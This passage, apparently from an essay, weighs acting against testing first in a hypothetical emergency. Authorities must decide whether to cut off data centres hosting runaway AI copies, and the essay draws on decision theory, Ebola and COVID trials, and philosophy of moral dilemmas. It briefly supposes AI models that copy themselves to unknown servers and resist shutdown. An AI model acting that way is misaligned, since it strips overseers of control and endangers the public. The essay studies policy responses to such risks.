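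Scher and colleagues agree with Karnofsky that if only the cautious developers stop, others will carry on, but they conclude that everyone must stop. They are especially doubtful about using early AGI to solve the alignment problem for later systems, which was part of Magma's plan. Early systems may not be capable enough to solve it quickly, and more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. Scher and colleagues add that companies pursuing this approach have not published detailed plans for it.

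Their criticism gives Magma a good reason to prefer a general halt if it can get one. If it can't, Karnofsky's comparison is the right place to start in deciding what to do, provided it includes the danger that would remain after deployment.

Since 2022, companies have also released a long series of increasingly capable models, so developers have faced the decision repeatedly, rather than once as in the story. A developer can learn from each release before making the next, but it can also cite a careless rival to justify each decision, and the rival can cite the developer in the same way.

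## Acting now compared with testing first

The lesser evil argument usually compares using a measure with leaving it unused, but people can often test the measure first and then decide. The authorities in the data-centre example say they do not have the month a proper trial would take. Whether they are right depends on how dangerous it would be to wait that month and how much they would learn from the trial, and they can try to estimate both.

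According to the law firm Wiggin, the International AI Safety Report 2026 calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Evidence about AI risks and remedies emerges slowly while the technology advances quickly, so policymakers must either act on limited evidence or wait for more and perhaps intervene too late. Decision theory shows which facts the choice depends on, but it cannot remove the dilemma.

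### What a test is worth

The **expected value** of an option is the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. If the only result that matters is whether a catastrophe happens, such as the loss of the national power grid for weeks, the best option is the one with the lowest chance of catastrophe.

Suppose that doing nothing carries a 20 per cent risk. The authorities think the cut-off order has a 60 per cent chance of working, which would cut the risk to 5 per cent. They think it has a 40 per cent chance of backfiring, perhaps by disabling the systems that defenders are using, which would raise the risk to 30 per cent. Acting now therefore leaves a risk of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 30, or 15 per cent. If the only alternative is doing nothing, the authorities should send the order.

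Suppose a month-long trial would show for certain whether the order works. If it works, the authorities send it and face a 5 per cent risk. If it would backfire, they don't send it and face a 20 per cent risk instead of 30. The average risk is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20, or 11 per cent.

The trial lowers the risk from 15% to 11%. This reduction of four percentage points is the **value of information**, the improvement people can expect from learning something before they choose. All of it comes from cases in which the trial stops the authorities from making a mistake, so a trial that could not change their decision would have no value.

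But the catastrophe may strike during the month. If the chance of that is *h*, testing first leaves a total risk of *h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.11, because the 11 per cent applies only if the month passes safely. Testing and acting now are equally good when

*h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.11 = 0.15

which makes *h* equal to 0.04 ÷ 0.89, or about 4.5 per cent. If the month is less dangerous than that, the authorities should test first, and if it is more dangerous they should send the order.

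Real trials are less reliable. Suppose this one is right 80 per cent of the time. If the order works, the average risk after the trial is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20, or 8 per cent. If the order would backfire, it is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30, or 22 per cent. Weighting these by 60 and 40 per cent gives an overall risk of 13.6 per cent, and the threshold for *h* falls to about 1.6 per cent. A trial that was right less than about 69 per cent of the time would be useless, because the authorities should send the order even after a bad result.

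A quick, rough test can be better than a slow, thorough one. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.4 per cent a day, it builds up to about 11 per cent over 30 days, which makes even a perfect month-long trial far too slow. A one-day trial that is right 80 per cent of the time leaves a total risk of about 13.9 per cent, compared with 15 per cent from acting at once. Authorities who rule out testing because the proper trial takes a month may overlook a shorter trial that would reduce the risk.

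The thresholds also show why a standing risk rarely justifies skipping tests. A 5 per cent risk spread evenly over ten years is about 0.04 per cent a month, roughly a hundredth of the threshold for the perfect trial.

### What the calculation leaves out

The model includes only catastrophes, but the order might kill hospital patients even when it works. Including those deaths makes testing look better, because authorities who act now always send the order, while those who wait for a perfect trial send it at most 60 per cent of the time.

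It also leaves out the option of a partial order. The authorities could cut off a tenth of the sites today, which might slow the attack, and they would learn something about the rest.

Delay can weaken a measure. If the copies spread during the month, so that a working order cuts the risk only to 10 per cent, the risk with a perfect trial is 14 per cent instead of 11. The threshold for *h* then falls to about 1.2 per cent.

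The formula adds the month's danger to all the later danger, but the 20 per cent risk of doing nothing might already include the first month. If it does, the formula overstates the risk of testing first. In that case, if a working order removes three-quarters of whatever risk remains when the authorities send it, testing is better whenever *h* is below about 8.9 per cent.

The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody has the data to tell whether the order has a 60 per cent or a 40 per cent chance of working, yet at 40 per cent sending it untested is no better than doing nothing, and at 30 per cent it is worse, leaving a risk of 22.5 per cent. The arithmetic still helps identify which disagreements matter. For instance, if everyone estimates *h* at 10 per cent or more, advisers can stop arguing about *h* and focus on whether the order works.

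### Choices that people cannot undo

Testing first matters more when people can't easily reverse a measure, because they can't just use it and stop if it goes wrong. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the economics of this for environmental decisions. People who flood a valley to build a dam can't get the valley back, but if they wait a year, they can still build the dam and may know more by then.

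Waiting has an extra value, which economists call **quasi-option value**. The OECD defines it as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) sets out a two-period version. As an invented example, suppose a dam would earn 10 in its first year. After that, it would have a 60 per cent chance of bringing a further benefit of 100 and a 40 per cent chance of doing damage worth 50. Building now is worth 10 + 60 − 20 = 50 on average.

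Waiting a year gives up the 10. But if the owner learns by then how the dam would turn out, they will build it only in the good case, so waiting is worth 60. An owner who overlooked the chance of learning this would expect to build next year without knowing the outcome, and would value waiting at only 40. The difference of 20 is the quasi-option value, which equals the expected damage that the information lets the owner avoid.

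Uncertainty does not rule out every irreversible action, though people sometimes conclude that it does. If the dam would earn 30 in its first year, building now is worth 70 and waiting is still worth 60. Fisher and Hanemann stress that Arrow and Fisher never denied this. Irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, and people then weigh the remaining benefits against the costs as usual.

In an AI emergency, waiting can also have irreversible effects. Operators can restart a data centre, but nobody can undo the spread of a model's copies to unknown servers. The wish to keep options open may therefore be a reason for a short shutdown, but it is a strong reason against an electromagnetic pulse that burns out transformers. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* makes the related point that reversibility comes in degrees, and that a delay can use up the only period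 in which acting would help.

Delay also has quasi-option value only if people can learn something in the meantime. Vermeer thought the effects of a pulse on modern data centres were probably unknowable without setting one off. If so, a government that waited another month before using one would learn little more about its effects, although it might learn more about the attack.

Sometimes people can find out whether an irreversible action is worthwhile only by doing some of it. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and give the example of drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. In such cases, uncertainty is a reason to do some of the irreversible action now. They think these cases are less common than they look, because research can often answer the question separately. For example, a biologist can study whether a forest's plants have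 medicinal uses without clearing the forest.

How large a test needs to be depends on how early it provides the needed information. One exploratory well may tell a company all it needs to know about an oil field, but if the company learns nothing until half the field is in production, testing means carrying out much of the project. Testing the order at one data centre may be enough to learn how the hospitals that rely on it would cope, but not whether the order would stop AI copies that can move elsewhere.

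### Why precaution points both ways

People can invoke the precautionary principle to argue either for acting now or for testing first. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* quotes the best-known version, from the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, which states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. If the same principle applied to AI, a minister could use it to defend the cut-off order, because the attack threatens serious damage and certainty will come too late, while a hospital could use it to argue for protecting its servers from the order.

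In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes strong versions of the precautionary principle, which put the burden of proof on anyone who creates a potential risk and require regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. He says that such a principle "leads in no direction at all". Every step creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids all of them.

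In the data-centre example, a rule against any option with a 10 per cent or more risk of catastrophe forbids doing nothing (20 per cent), sending the order now (15 per cent) and running even a perfect trial (at least 11 per cent). Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful anyway because they notice only some of the risks. People will apply it to the copies if they have just watched a report about runaway AI, but to the order if they have a parent in intensive care.

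Weaker versions avoid the paralysis. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, a shorter article by Sunstein, distinguishes them from the strong version, which reverses the burden of proof and also covers threats that are neither serious nor irreversible. The problem with the weaker versions is that almost everyone already agrees with them, since few people think a government must be certain of a disaster before it acts to prevent it.

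Philosophers have tried to find a position in between. In 2014 Daniel Steel proposed a consistency test, under which nobody may justify a precaution with a version of the precautionary principle that would also rule that precaution out. If it would, they have to change how much harm, or how much evidence of harm, is needed for the principle to apply. Among the precautions that pass, people should prefer the less costly ones. In the example, raising the limit from 10 to 16 per cent would allow the order and still rule out doing nothing. The test gives usable advice, but the authorities would still have to explain why the limit should be 16 per cent, since they may have picked that number because it allows the order.

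Gardiner had suggested another repair in 2006. He would apply the principle only when people have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what a safe option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. They should then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is a good argument against, say, building a dangerous AI system when holding back would only mean losing some convenience. It is much less useful once the system is attacking, because no safe option remains.

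In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, the philosopher Rupert Read argues that the principle escapes the usual criticisms when it is limited to threats whose downside could be indefinitely bad. A few days without data centres would do terrible but limited harm, while a runaway model might do unlimited harm, so Read's version seems to support the cut-off order, assuming the order has some chance of working. It doesn't settle whether to detonate nuclear weapons in space, because that might start a nuclear war.

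### Baum's great downside dilemma

In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) says civilisation faces a great downside dilemma when it must decide whether to take a risk that would greatly improve the human condition if things went well but might end civilisation if they went badly. His examples are climate engineering by injecting particles into the stratosphere and launching an AGI.

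Baum compares the dilemma to Russian roulette. Most people would refuse to play for a million dollars, but someone who was broke and ill with a disease they could not afford to treat might reasonably consider it. He concludes that desperate circumstances can justify desperate risks, depending on the details of each case.

One of his cases is an AGI with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, when humanity would otherwise have a 60 per cent chance of dying out from something else. He leaves open whether to launch it. As with Magma's system, the comparison has to include the dangers that would remain after launch. On these numbers, launching would be worthwhile only if a successful AGI reduced the other risk from 60 per cent to below 20.

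Baum is more definite about cooling the planet with particles in the stratosphere. If a war or pandemic stopped people from replacing the particles, sudden warming would hit a population already in trouble. He cites estimates that the chance of nuclear war is between 0.1 and 1 per cent a year, and the scheme might have to run for centuries. Over 500 years, those rates give a cumulative chance of about 39 to 99 per cent. He thinks civilisation could plausibly survive the worst of ordinary warming but not this double catastrophe. If so, it may be best to refuse the technology, however painful the warming gets and however unlikely the interruption is.

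The last part is hard to accept. If the chance of an interruption were one in a billion, refusing would mean certain suffering for billions of people and add almost no safety. Baum reaches this conclusion by giving enormous weight to the future generations who would never live if civilisation ended, and readers who give them less weight can reject it. His warning about interruption still holds, and it applies to some AI measures. A network block that contains a rogue model without removing it has to work every day, and it may fail while the people maintaining it are dealing with another crisis.

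His most useful advice is to avoid desperate circumstances. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions reduces both ordinary warming and the rebound if the particle injections stop. Hospitals that practise working without the network similarly reduce the harm from an AI emergency, and give the authorities less reason to gamble on an unverified measure.

### Ebola, 2014 to 2019

Doctors have had to choose between treating and testing in many emergencies, and they have kept better records than anyone else. In the West African Ebola epidemic, which spread widely from 2014, they gave patients several experimental treatments, mostly outside randomised trials. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, so the groups should otherwise be much alike. *Anti-Ebola therapy for patients with Ebola virus disease*, a review of the evidence, lists eight non-randomised studies and one randomised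 trial, which enrolled 72 people, about 0.25 per cent of the epidemic's patients.

*A randomized, controlled trial of ZMapp for ebola virus infection* (2016) tested a mixture of three antibodies that had worked very well in monkeys. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the researchers planned to enrol 200 patients but started only in March 2015, and the outbreak ended before they could. Among the patients they could assess, 8 of 36 who received ZMapp with standard care died (22 per cent), compared with 13 of 35 who received standard care alone (37 per cent). The researchers calculated a 91.2 per cent probability that ZMapp helped, below the 97.5 per cent they had decided in advance to require.

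A doctor who had to treat a patient the next day could reasonably have acted on 91 per cent, and many took that view. *Safeguarding against Ebola* says that ZMapp was by then widely accepted as part of standard care.

Another outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018. Doctors at first gave patients four experimental drugs under a monitored emergency programme, which *The Evolution of Medical Countermeasures for Ebola Virus Disease* describes as a bridge to a trial. The trial, called PALM, started about four months after the outbreak was declared. Its organisers used ZMapp as the control and tested three alternatives against it: the antiviral remdesivir and the antibody treatments mAb114 and REGN-EB3.

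*A randomized, controlled trial of Ebola Virus Disease therapeutics* (Mulangu, Dodd and colleagues) enrolled 681 patients between 20 November 2018 and 9 August 2019. The final analysis covered 673 of them, according to NIH's *Investigational Drugs Reduce Risk of Death from Ebola Virus Disease* (2019).

| Drug | Patients | Deaths within 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| ZMapp | 169 | 84 (50%) |
| Remdesivir | 175 | 93 (53%) |
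| mAb114 | 174 | 61 (35%) |
| REGN-EB3 | 155 | 52 (34%) |

REGN-EB3 was added to the trial in January 2019, so the fair comparison is with the 154 ZMapp patients who enrolled from then on, of whom 79 (51 per cent) died. Among patients with less virus in their blood, about 10 per cent died on either mAb114 or REGN-EB3, compared with 25 per cent on ZMapp. On 9 August the trial's safety monitors recommended giving new patients only mAb114 or REGN-EB3. The staff got these results despite an unreliable power supply and violent attacks that forced some of them to evacuate.

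If doctors had kept giving everyone ZMapp, the drug they believed in, about 15 more patients in every 100 would have died than on the better drugs, and nobody would have known. ZMapp may still have been better than no drug. PALM had no group on standard care alone, and *Effects of therapies for Ebola virus disease*, a later analysis that combined the trials, found it very uncertain whether ZMapp reduces deaths. So doctors can be fairly confident that a treatment is better than nothing and still be wrong to think it is the best one available.

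The trial also gave some patients less effective drugs. If the 344 patients on ZMapp or remdesivir had died at the same rate as those on the other two drugs, about 59 fewer would have died. But nobody could have reliably picked the better drugs in November 2018, and later patients benefited from the trial's results.

### COVID-19, 2020

Early in the American response to COVID-19, hydroxychloroquine, an old treatment for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, looked safe and promising. On 28 March 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it and the related drug chloroquine for emergency use in hospital patients who could not take part in a trial.

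In a memo that June, the FDA (2020) described the evidence it had relied on. The drugs acted against the virus in laboratory cells. A brief report from China on 100 patients said they improved on chloroquine, but did not specify what the drug was compared with. A French survey of 20 patients found that hydroxychloroquine reduced the amount of virus. Doctors also knew the drugs' side effects well from using them to treat other diseases.

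The authorisation was narrow, but use was widespread. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* cites a group of 1,376 hospital patients in New York, 59 per cent of whom received hydroxychloroquine in March and April. Of almost 700 trials of COVID-19 treatments that began in the first quarter of 2020, about one in five concerned hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, which left fewer patients and staff for testing other treatments.

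Meanwhile, British researchers were running the RECOVERY trial at 176 hospitals, comparing several treatments at once with usual care. Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) reported the hydroxychloroquine results for patients who enrolled between 25 March and 5 June. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2020) reported the results for dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, in patients who enrolled between 19 March and 8 June. The table gives deaths within 28 days.

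| Treatment and patients | Deaths with treatment | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine, all patients | 421 of 1,561 (27.0%) | 790 of 3,155 (25.0%) |
| Dexamethasone, all patients | 482 of 2,104 (22.9%) | 1,110 of 4,321 (25.7%) |
| Dexamethasone, on a ventilator | 29.3% of 324 | 41.4% of 683 |
| Dexamethasone, on oxygen only | 23.3% of 1,279 | 26.2% of 2,604 |
| Dexamethasone, on neither | 17.8% of 501 | 14.0% of 1,034 |

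Hydroxychloroquine did not save lives. Patients given the drug died at a slightly higher rate, which may be due to chance, but they also stayed in hospital longer, a median of 16 days compared with 13. Those who were not on a ventilator at the start were more likely to need one or die.

The FDA withdrew its authorisation on 15 June, citing the trial. It had also recalculated the dose and found that the authorised amount was unlikely to affect the virus in a patient's lungs. A dose large enough to do so would have been too toxic. *Current COVID-19 treatments* lists the results of an earlier small trial of chloroquine, in which 16 of 41 patients on a high dose died, compared with 6 of 40 on a low dose.

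Dexamethasone had looked much less promising. Many guidelines advised against steroids or ruled them out. Yet dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight patients on ventilators. It showed no benefit for patients who needed no help with breathing, and may have harmed them. The trial leaders announced the result eleven days after the one for hydroxychloroquine, as *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* recounts.

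Expert opinion in March 2020 was thus too hopeful about one drug and too pessimistic about the other. Waiting for proof before treating anyone would also have been a poor policy, because the proof came from treating people. RECOVERY's doctors gave thousands of patients an unproven drug and found out whether it worked by giving it to only some patients. When there are many cases to treat, it is often possible to act and test at the same time.

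### One event and no control group

An AI catastrophe might happen only once, and nobody could run a randomized trial of a shutdown order on runaway models. A single good outcome would be weak evidence that the order worked, because if the authorities sent it and the attack stopped, the attack might have been about to stop anyway.

Smaller incidents are common enough to learn from. A company whose monitors raise hundreds of alerts a month could immediately pause the agents in a random half of the less serious cases, investigate first in the other half, and compare the damage and lost work. This would require few resources and would test the people as well as the software. The results might not hold for a far more capable model that was trying to avoid shutdown, just as ZMapp's success in monkeys did not settle whether it worked in people.

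During one large incident, the authorities could still stagger the order. Suppose copies are running at 200 sites, and officials cut off 20 of them, chosen at random, an hour before the rest. They would quickly see how hospitals near those 20 sites coped compared with hospitals near the other 180. They would learn less about the order's effect on the attack, because copies might move elsewhere before the cut. The 20 sites would then look clean and the order would look like a complete success, although the number of copies had not changed. Dexamethasone trials don't have this problem, because treating one patient does not drive the virus into another. The medical method is therefore more useful here for measuring side effects than for testing whether a measure works.

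Testing can also take too long. RECOVERY took about eleven weeks to reach a result on each drug, which was very fast for medicine but far too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The two Ebola trials show the importance of starting early. The ZMapp trial began when the epidemic was already fading, and it ran out of patients. PALM's organisers built on that experience and had a protocol ready within months. The AI equivalent would be a plan, written in advance, for which sites to cut first, what to measure there and what result would stop the order.

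The hydroxychloroquine case also suggests that the 60 per cent chance of success in the data-centre example may be too high. The drug had a plausible mechanism, encouraging laboratory results and support from respected doctors. Researchers have tested thousands of drugs in humans, and most that looked good enough to enter trials never won approval. There is no such record for emergency AI measures. If they fail as often as drugs do, the order's real chance of working could easily be below 40 per cent, and sending it untested would then be worse than doing nothing.

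When nobody can run a trial, people have to rely more on theory. Baum describes how some physicists feared in 1945 that the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They couldn't test this on a smaller scale, so they relied on calculations, which showed that the chance was extremely low. Their report still called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. The physicists were right, but they had decades of physics to draw on, and nobody has a comparable theory of how an advanced AI model will respond when people try to shut it down.

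## The objection that every option would be wrong

Suppose the authorities in the data-centre example already knew everything they could learn from a trial. The attack is real and will kill 3,000 people. The cut-off order will stop it, but 30 hospital patients will die in the outage. Someone who accepts the lesser evil argument will probably conclude that the authorities ought to send the order. The **moral dilemma objection** is that sending it may be wrong even though it is the best option, because every option may be wrong.

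### Dilemmas and other hard choices

In the strict sense, a **moral dilemma** is a situation in which every available option, including doing nothing, is morally wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes the standard case: a person ought to do each of two things and can do either one but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. People also use "dilemma" loosely for almost any difficult decision, such as which of two jobs to take.

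In most moral conflicts, one duty overrides the other, so they are not dilemmas. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers someone who borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone mad. The borrower has a duty to return the weapon, but protecting people from harm matters more here, so the borrower does nothing wrong by keeping it.

Uncertainty about what is right can also look like a true dilemma, in which every option would be wrong even if the person knew how each would turn out. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who wanted to fight the Germans after they had killed his brother in 1940, but whose mother depended on him. The student's problem may only be that he doesn't know enough. If he could be sure of making a real difference to the war, perhaps he ought to fight, and if he could be sure of making none, he ought to stay at home.

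This is a useful test for unverified measures. If the authorities would know what to do once they learned whether the order works, their problem is uncertainty, and a trial would help them more than philosophical argument. The case above therefore assumes that they already know whether the order works.

The best-known candidate for a true dilemma comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi camp tells Sophie to choose which one of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. She saves her son, and years later she kills herself. She has the same duty to protect each child, so neither duty can override the other, and no further information would make the choice easier.

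Philosophers who deny that dilemmas exist say that Sophie's duty was to save one child or the other, and that she fulfilled it. They compare her to a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning people, and few would say that the swimmer does wrong. The comparison is partly fair, but the swimmer does not have to hand anyone over to be killed, which is probably why many people who have no doubts about the swimmer are much less sure about Sophie.

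Svoboda discusses a milder case. Someone promises George to watch a film at his house at six on Monday, then promises Terrence to go for a walk at the same time. Whichever promise he keeps, he will break the other. Unlike Sophie, he caused his own dilemma, and philosophers disagree about whether that matters, as they do about emergencies that people helped to cause. The case is still useful for examining the logic because it isn't distressing enough to distract from the argument.

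### How a dilemma leads to a contradiction

Kant, Mill and many other philosophers assumed that a good moral theory would rule out dilemmas. One reason to agree is that dilemmas conflict with two principles that seem obvious. Here A stands for watching the film with George, and B for walking with Terrence.

1. I ought to do A.
2. I ought to do B.
3. I cannot do both A and B.
4. If I ought to do A and I ought to do B, then I ought to do both A and B.
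5. If I ought to do both A and B, then I can do both A and B.
6. So I ought to do both A and B (from 1, 2 and 4).
7. But it is not true that I ought to do both A and B (from 3 and 5).

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one of the first five lines must be false. Lines 1 to 3 just describe the dilemma. Line 4 is the **agglomeration principle**, which says that duties combine. If I ought to pay the rent and ought to feed the dog, it seems I ought to do both. Line 5 applies the principle that **"ought implies can"**, which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

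A contradiction also follows without either principle. I ought to walk with Terrence at six, which means not watching the film. If people ought to do whatever their duties necessarily involve, then I ought not to watch the film. But I promised George that I would watch it, so I also ought to watch it. Hardly anyone accepts that the same act can be both required and forbidden.

### Which principle to give up

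Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration in his 1965 paper "Ethical Consistency". His reason, quoted in Beirlaen's *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (2011), was that people who understand that their duties conflict think they ought to do *each* of the two things but don't think they ought to do both. Williams thought this was consistent, because they can also do each but not both.

He also thought conflicts between duties differ from conflicts between beliefs. If I believe my train leaves at five and also that it leaves at six, I have to drop at least one belief once I notice the conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he held that people can be rational without thinking they could eventually eliminate ethical conflicts.

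Beirlaen agrees with Williams about moral conflict but thinks that dropping agglomeration entirely goes too far. Suppose the law says that Smith ought either to fight in the army or to perform some other national service, and that as a pacifist he ought not to fight. He clearly ought to perform the other service, but the usual proof of this requires combining his two duties. Beirlaen therefore proposes that duties combine only when they can be fulfilled together. This rule lets Smith's duties combine but not the promises to George and Terrence, which can't both be kept.

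The same approach offers a reply to the other argument. Williams held that duties conflict because of the world, not logic. Keeping two promises isn't contradictory, and only facts about time and distance prevent it. So a defender of dilemmas can say that a duty extends only to what *logically* follows from it, and that the duty to walk with Terrence creates no duty to miss the film. But people often do reason from facts about the world to further duties. If I ought to be at the hospital by six and the only bus leaves at five, I ought to catch the bus. A defender who gives this reply has to explain why this reasoning is sound if the reasoning about the film is not.

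Ruth Barcan Marcus (1980) defended the idea that there are real moral dilemmas by arguing that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people could always obey all of them. She imagined a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules give no answer when a black two meets a red ace, but they are consistent because the cards might fall so that this never happens. In Marcus's view, as Greenspan (1983) reports it, a doctor who ought to save each of two patients but has time for only one is in a real dilemma, though the doctor's moral code, like the rules of the card game, may still be consistent.

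Marcus also reinterpreted "ought implies can". She accepted that people can fulfil each of their duties individually. She turned the stronger claim, that they can fulfil all of them together, into an instruction that people ought to live and arrange their institutions so that they can. On her view, a dilemma is a reason to change the circumstances that produced it, for example by hiring a second doctor.

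Lisa Tessman rejects the principle that "ought implies can". *Moral Failure* (Tessman 2016), her reply to critics of her book of that title, distinguishes negotiable requirements from non-negotiable ones. A negotiable requirement lapses when something more important overrides it, because people can replace or compensate for what is lost, but a non-negotiable one still binds a person who cannot fulfil it. Her test for a non-negotiable requirement is whether breaking it would impose "a cost that no one should have to bear", as quoted in Carbonell's review of the book.

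Tessman's evidence is mostly about how people respond to those they love. Parents who cannot protect a child from some harm may still feel that they must, and would think it monstrous to reason their way out of that feeling. She argues that if people always checked first whether they could fulfil a duty, they would lose a valuable way of responding to one another. She thinks someone who fails to do the impossible should recognise the failure with pain, which she distinguishes from guilt, but does not deserve blame.

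Carbonell doubts that feeling required to do something shows that morality requires it. A parent who feels that she failed to cure her child's incurable cancer may be wondering whether one more night of research would have turned up a promising trial. In that case she is not sure that the task was impossible, and her feeling is compatible with "ought implies can". In *The Impossible Demands of Morality* (Blog of the APA, 2017), Tessman describes a related objection from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who pointed out that people often judge themselves to have failed at something impossible, but those around them usually don't judge them that way. Tessman replied that the view of the person in the situation should carry authority because that person has the emotional response that people value in one another. This reply explains why people should have the response, but it does much less to show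 that the response is accurate.

In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978), Terrance McConnell rejects moral dilemmas in order to keep the principles. He first answers the argument that people in such situations do wrong whatever they choose, because they feel terrible either way. People can properly regret having had only bad options without having chosen wrongly, but remorse involves believing that one has done wrong. Assuming that remorse is fitting therefore assumes that the situation was a dilemma, which is the point in dispute.

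McConnell also argues that people facing an apparent dilemma ask for advice, and later worry about whether they did the right thing. This seems sensible, but it would not be if they knew that both options were wrong. A defender of dilemmas can reply that these people are not sure whether their dilemma is real, so they ask in case there is a right answer. McConnell thinks this concedes too much. He asks what reason anyone could have to believe in real dilemmas if people should always treat a dilemma as merely apparent.

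McConnell's argument from advice is weaker than it looks, because someone can know that both options are wrong and still want to know which is worse. His reply to this is the claim that matters for emergencies. He says that if one option is the least evil, it is reasonable to conclude that the person really ought to take it, and then there is no dilemma.

The contradiction shows only that the five lines are not all true, so it cannot settle the dispute. Someone who is certain that Sophie could not avoid doing wrong will reject one of the principles because of her case, while someone more certain of the principles will conclude that she did no wrong. McConnell's position seems the better starting point for a decision by public officials, because Tessman's most persuasive examples depend on a kind of love that a minister does not have for 30 strangers.

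### Marring evils

Gardiner uses Sophie to show that people can agree about what someone should have done but disagree about what the choice did to her. Many readers think that Sophie made the right decision in a monstrous situation and shouldn't blame herself, because the guard is to blame. Others agree that her decision was defensible and that she is not to blame in the usual way, but think she is right to see it as a moral stain on her life.

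If these other readers are right, the choice is what Gardiner calls a **marring evil**. A person in a tragic situation justifiably chooses the lesser evil, but the choice still supports a serious negative moral judgement of their life as a whole. This judgement goes beyond sadness about bad luck, such as losing a leg in an accident, which makes a person's life worse but not morally worse.

He then asks why choosing to cool the planet might be a marring evil. One possible reason is that cooling may harm different people. Even if it did less harm overall than a climate catastrophe, it might cause a drought that killed people whom the catastrophe would have spared, and the choosers would have caused those deaths. The decision might also reveal something shameful about the choosers. Several climate scientists had described such schemes as arrogant, or as a way to avoid dealing with the cause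 of the problem. One compared them to giving a heroin addict methadone instead of slowly weaning the addict off the drug.

If marring evils exist, forcing someone to commit one may be a distinct and serious wrong. Gardiner imagines a future generation that faces sudden climate change and can prevent an immediate disaster only by burning large amounts of fossil fuel, which will harm later generations. Whoever put that generation in this position would have left it with bad options and also made it impossible for its members to choose without morally damaging their own lives.

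Gardiner writes that he is only surveying the moral terrain. He says that the idea of marring is controversial and that a full account of why geoengineering might mar a life would be a much larger project. He claims only that supporters of the lesser evil argument tend to ignore the possibility. So he hasn't shown that a climate emergency is a moral dilemma, let alone that an AI emergency is.

### Svoboda's version and his replies

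Svoboda uses Gardiner's suggestion to object directly to the lesser evil argument. If a climate emergency is a genuine dilemma, deploying solar radiation management would be impermissible even if it were the best option.

Svoboda's version is stricter than Gardiner's own because it says that the choice is impermissible. By Gardiner's definition, someone who commits a marring evil chooses *justifiably*, and in a dilemma, he says, a person cannot avoid acting in a way that is reprehensible "in at least some sense". A critic could therefore agree with Gardiner that a justified choice may stain a life and still reject the claim that the choice is forbidden. However, Gardiner invites the stricter reading by saying that those who deny genuine dilemmas also deny marring evils.

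Svoboda makes two main replies. First, he argues that the objection depends on the controversial thesis that genuine moral dilemmas are possible. If "ought implies can" is true by definition, they are impossible, because at least one option must be permissible in any emergency, however grim. Second, he argues that the objection leaves people without guidance when they most need it. He imagines someone who would much prefer to cut emissions but thinks that, if it is too late for that, people should use the least harmful method left. When told that this would be wrong, the person asks what else people ought to do. Svoboda thinks a defender of the objection has no plausible answer, since it would be very odd to say that people morally ought to do something impermissible.

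He also notes that if all the options are simply forbidden, people seem to have no sufficient moral reason to prefer one that does slight harm to one that does enormous harm. Yet the phrase "lesser evil" implies that they do.

### Whether the replies succeed

The first reply is reasonable but limited, because a thesis can be controversial and still true, and "ought implies can" is one of the principles in dispute. The reply does show that the mere possibility of a dilemma is not enough to support the objection. Someone who wants to block a measure that might save thousands of lives needs an argument that dilemmas exist and that this case is one.

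The guidance reply fails against a defender of dilemmas who thinks that wrongs come in degrees. For example, a man who is going to break his promise to Terrence ought at least to phone him. That advice applies only if he is going to do something wrong, and anyone in a dilemma will do something wrong. So the defender can tell the authorities that they should choose the least wrong option, since every option is wrong.

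The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2015) mentions a similar reply, that people in a dilemma should fulfil the most important of their obligations. Tessman goes further and separates what to do from whether doing it is right. She accepts that people need guidance and should be advised to take the best option, but she objects to the inference that someone who takes it has not failed.

Ranking wrongs may be especially difficult for Tessman. If no benefit can make up for breaking a non-negotiable requirement, it is not obvious how saving 3,000 people could count in favour of killing 30. She could say that both options break the same kind of requirement, and that letting the attack continue breaks it a hundred times as often. But this treats causing a death and failing to prevent one as equally bad, which many people deny. It also does not help when the wrongs differ in kind. If the only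 alternative to the order were to let a government read everyone's private messages for the next 20 years, someone might see that both options are wrong and have no idea how to rank them.

Denying that dilemmas exist doesn't solve this problem either. McConnell insists he only has to say that every hard case has a right answer, not what it is. But an answer nobody knows doesn't help officials who have an hour to decide any more than having no answer would. Sophie's case doesn't favour his side. He would tell her to save one child or the other, and someone who believes in dilemmas could say the same because losing both is worse, but neither could tell her which child to save.

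The guidance reply does not refute the moral dilemma objection, because the objection's supporters can answer that the authorities should do what is least wrong. But in giving that answer, they accept nearly everything the lesser evil argument was meant to establish. McConnell would say that "the least wrong thing to do" is just another name for what people ought to do.

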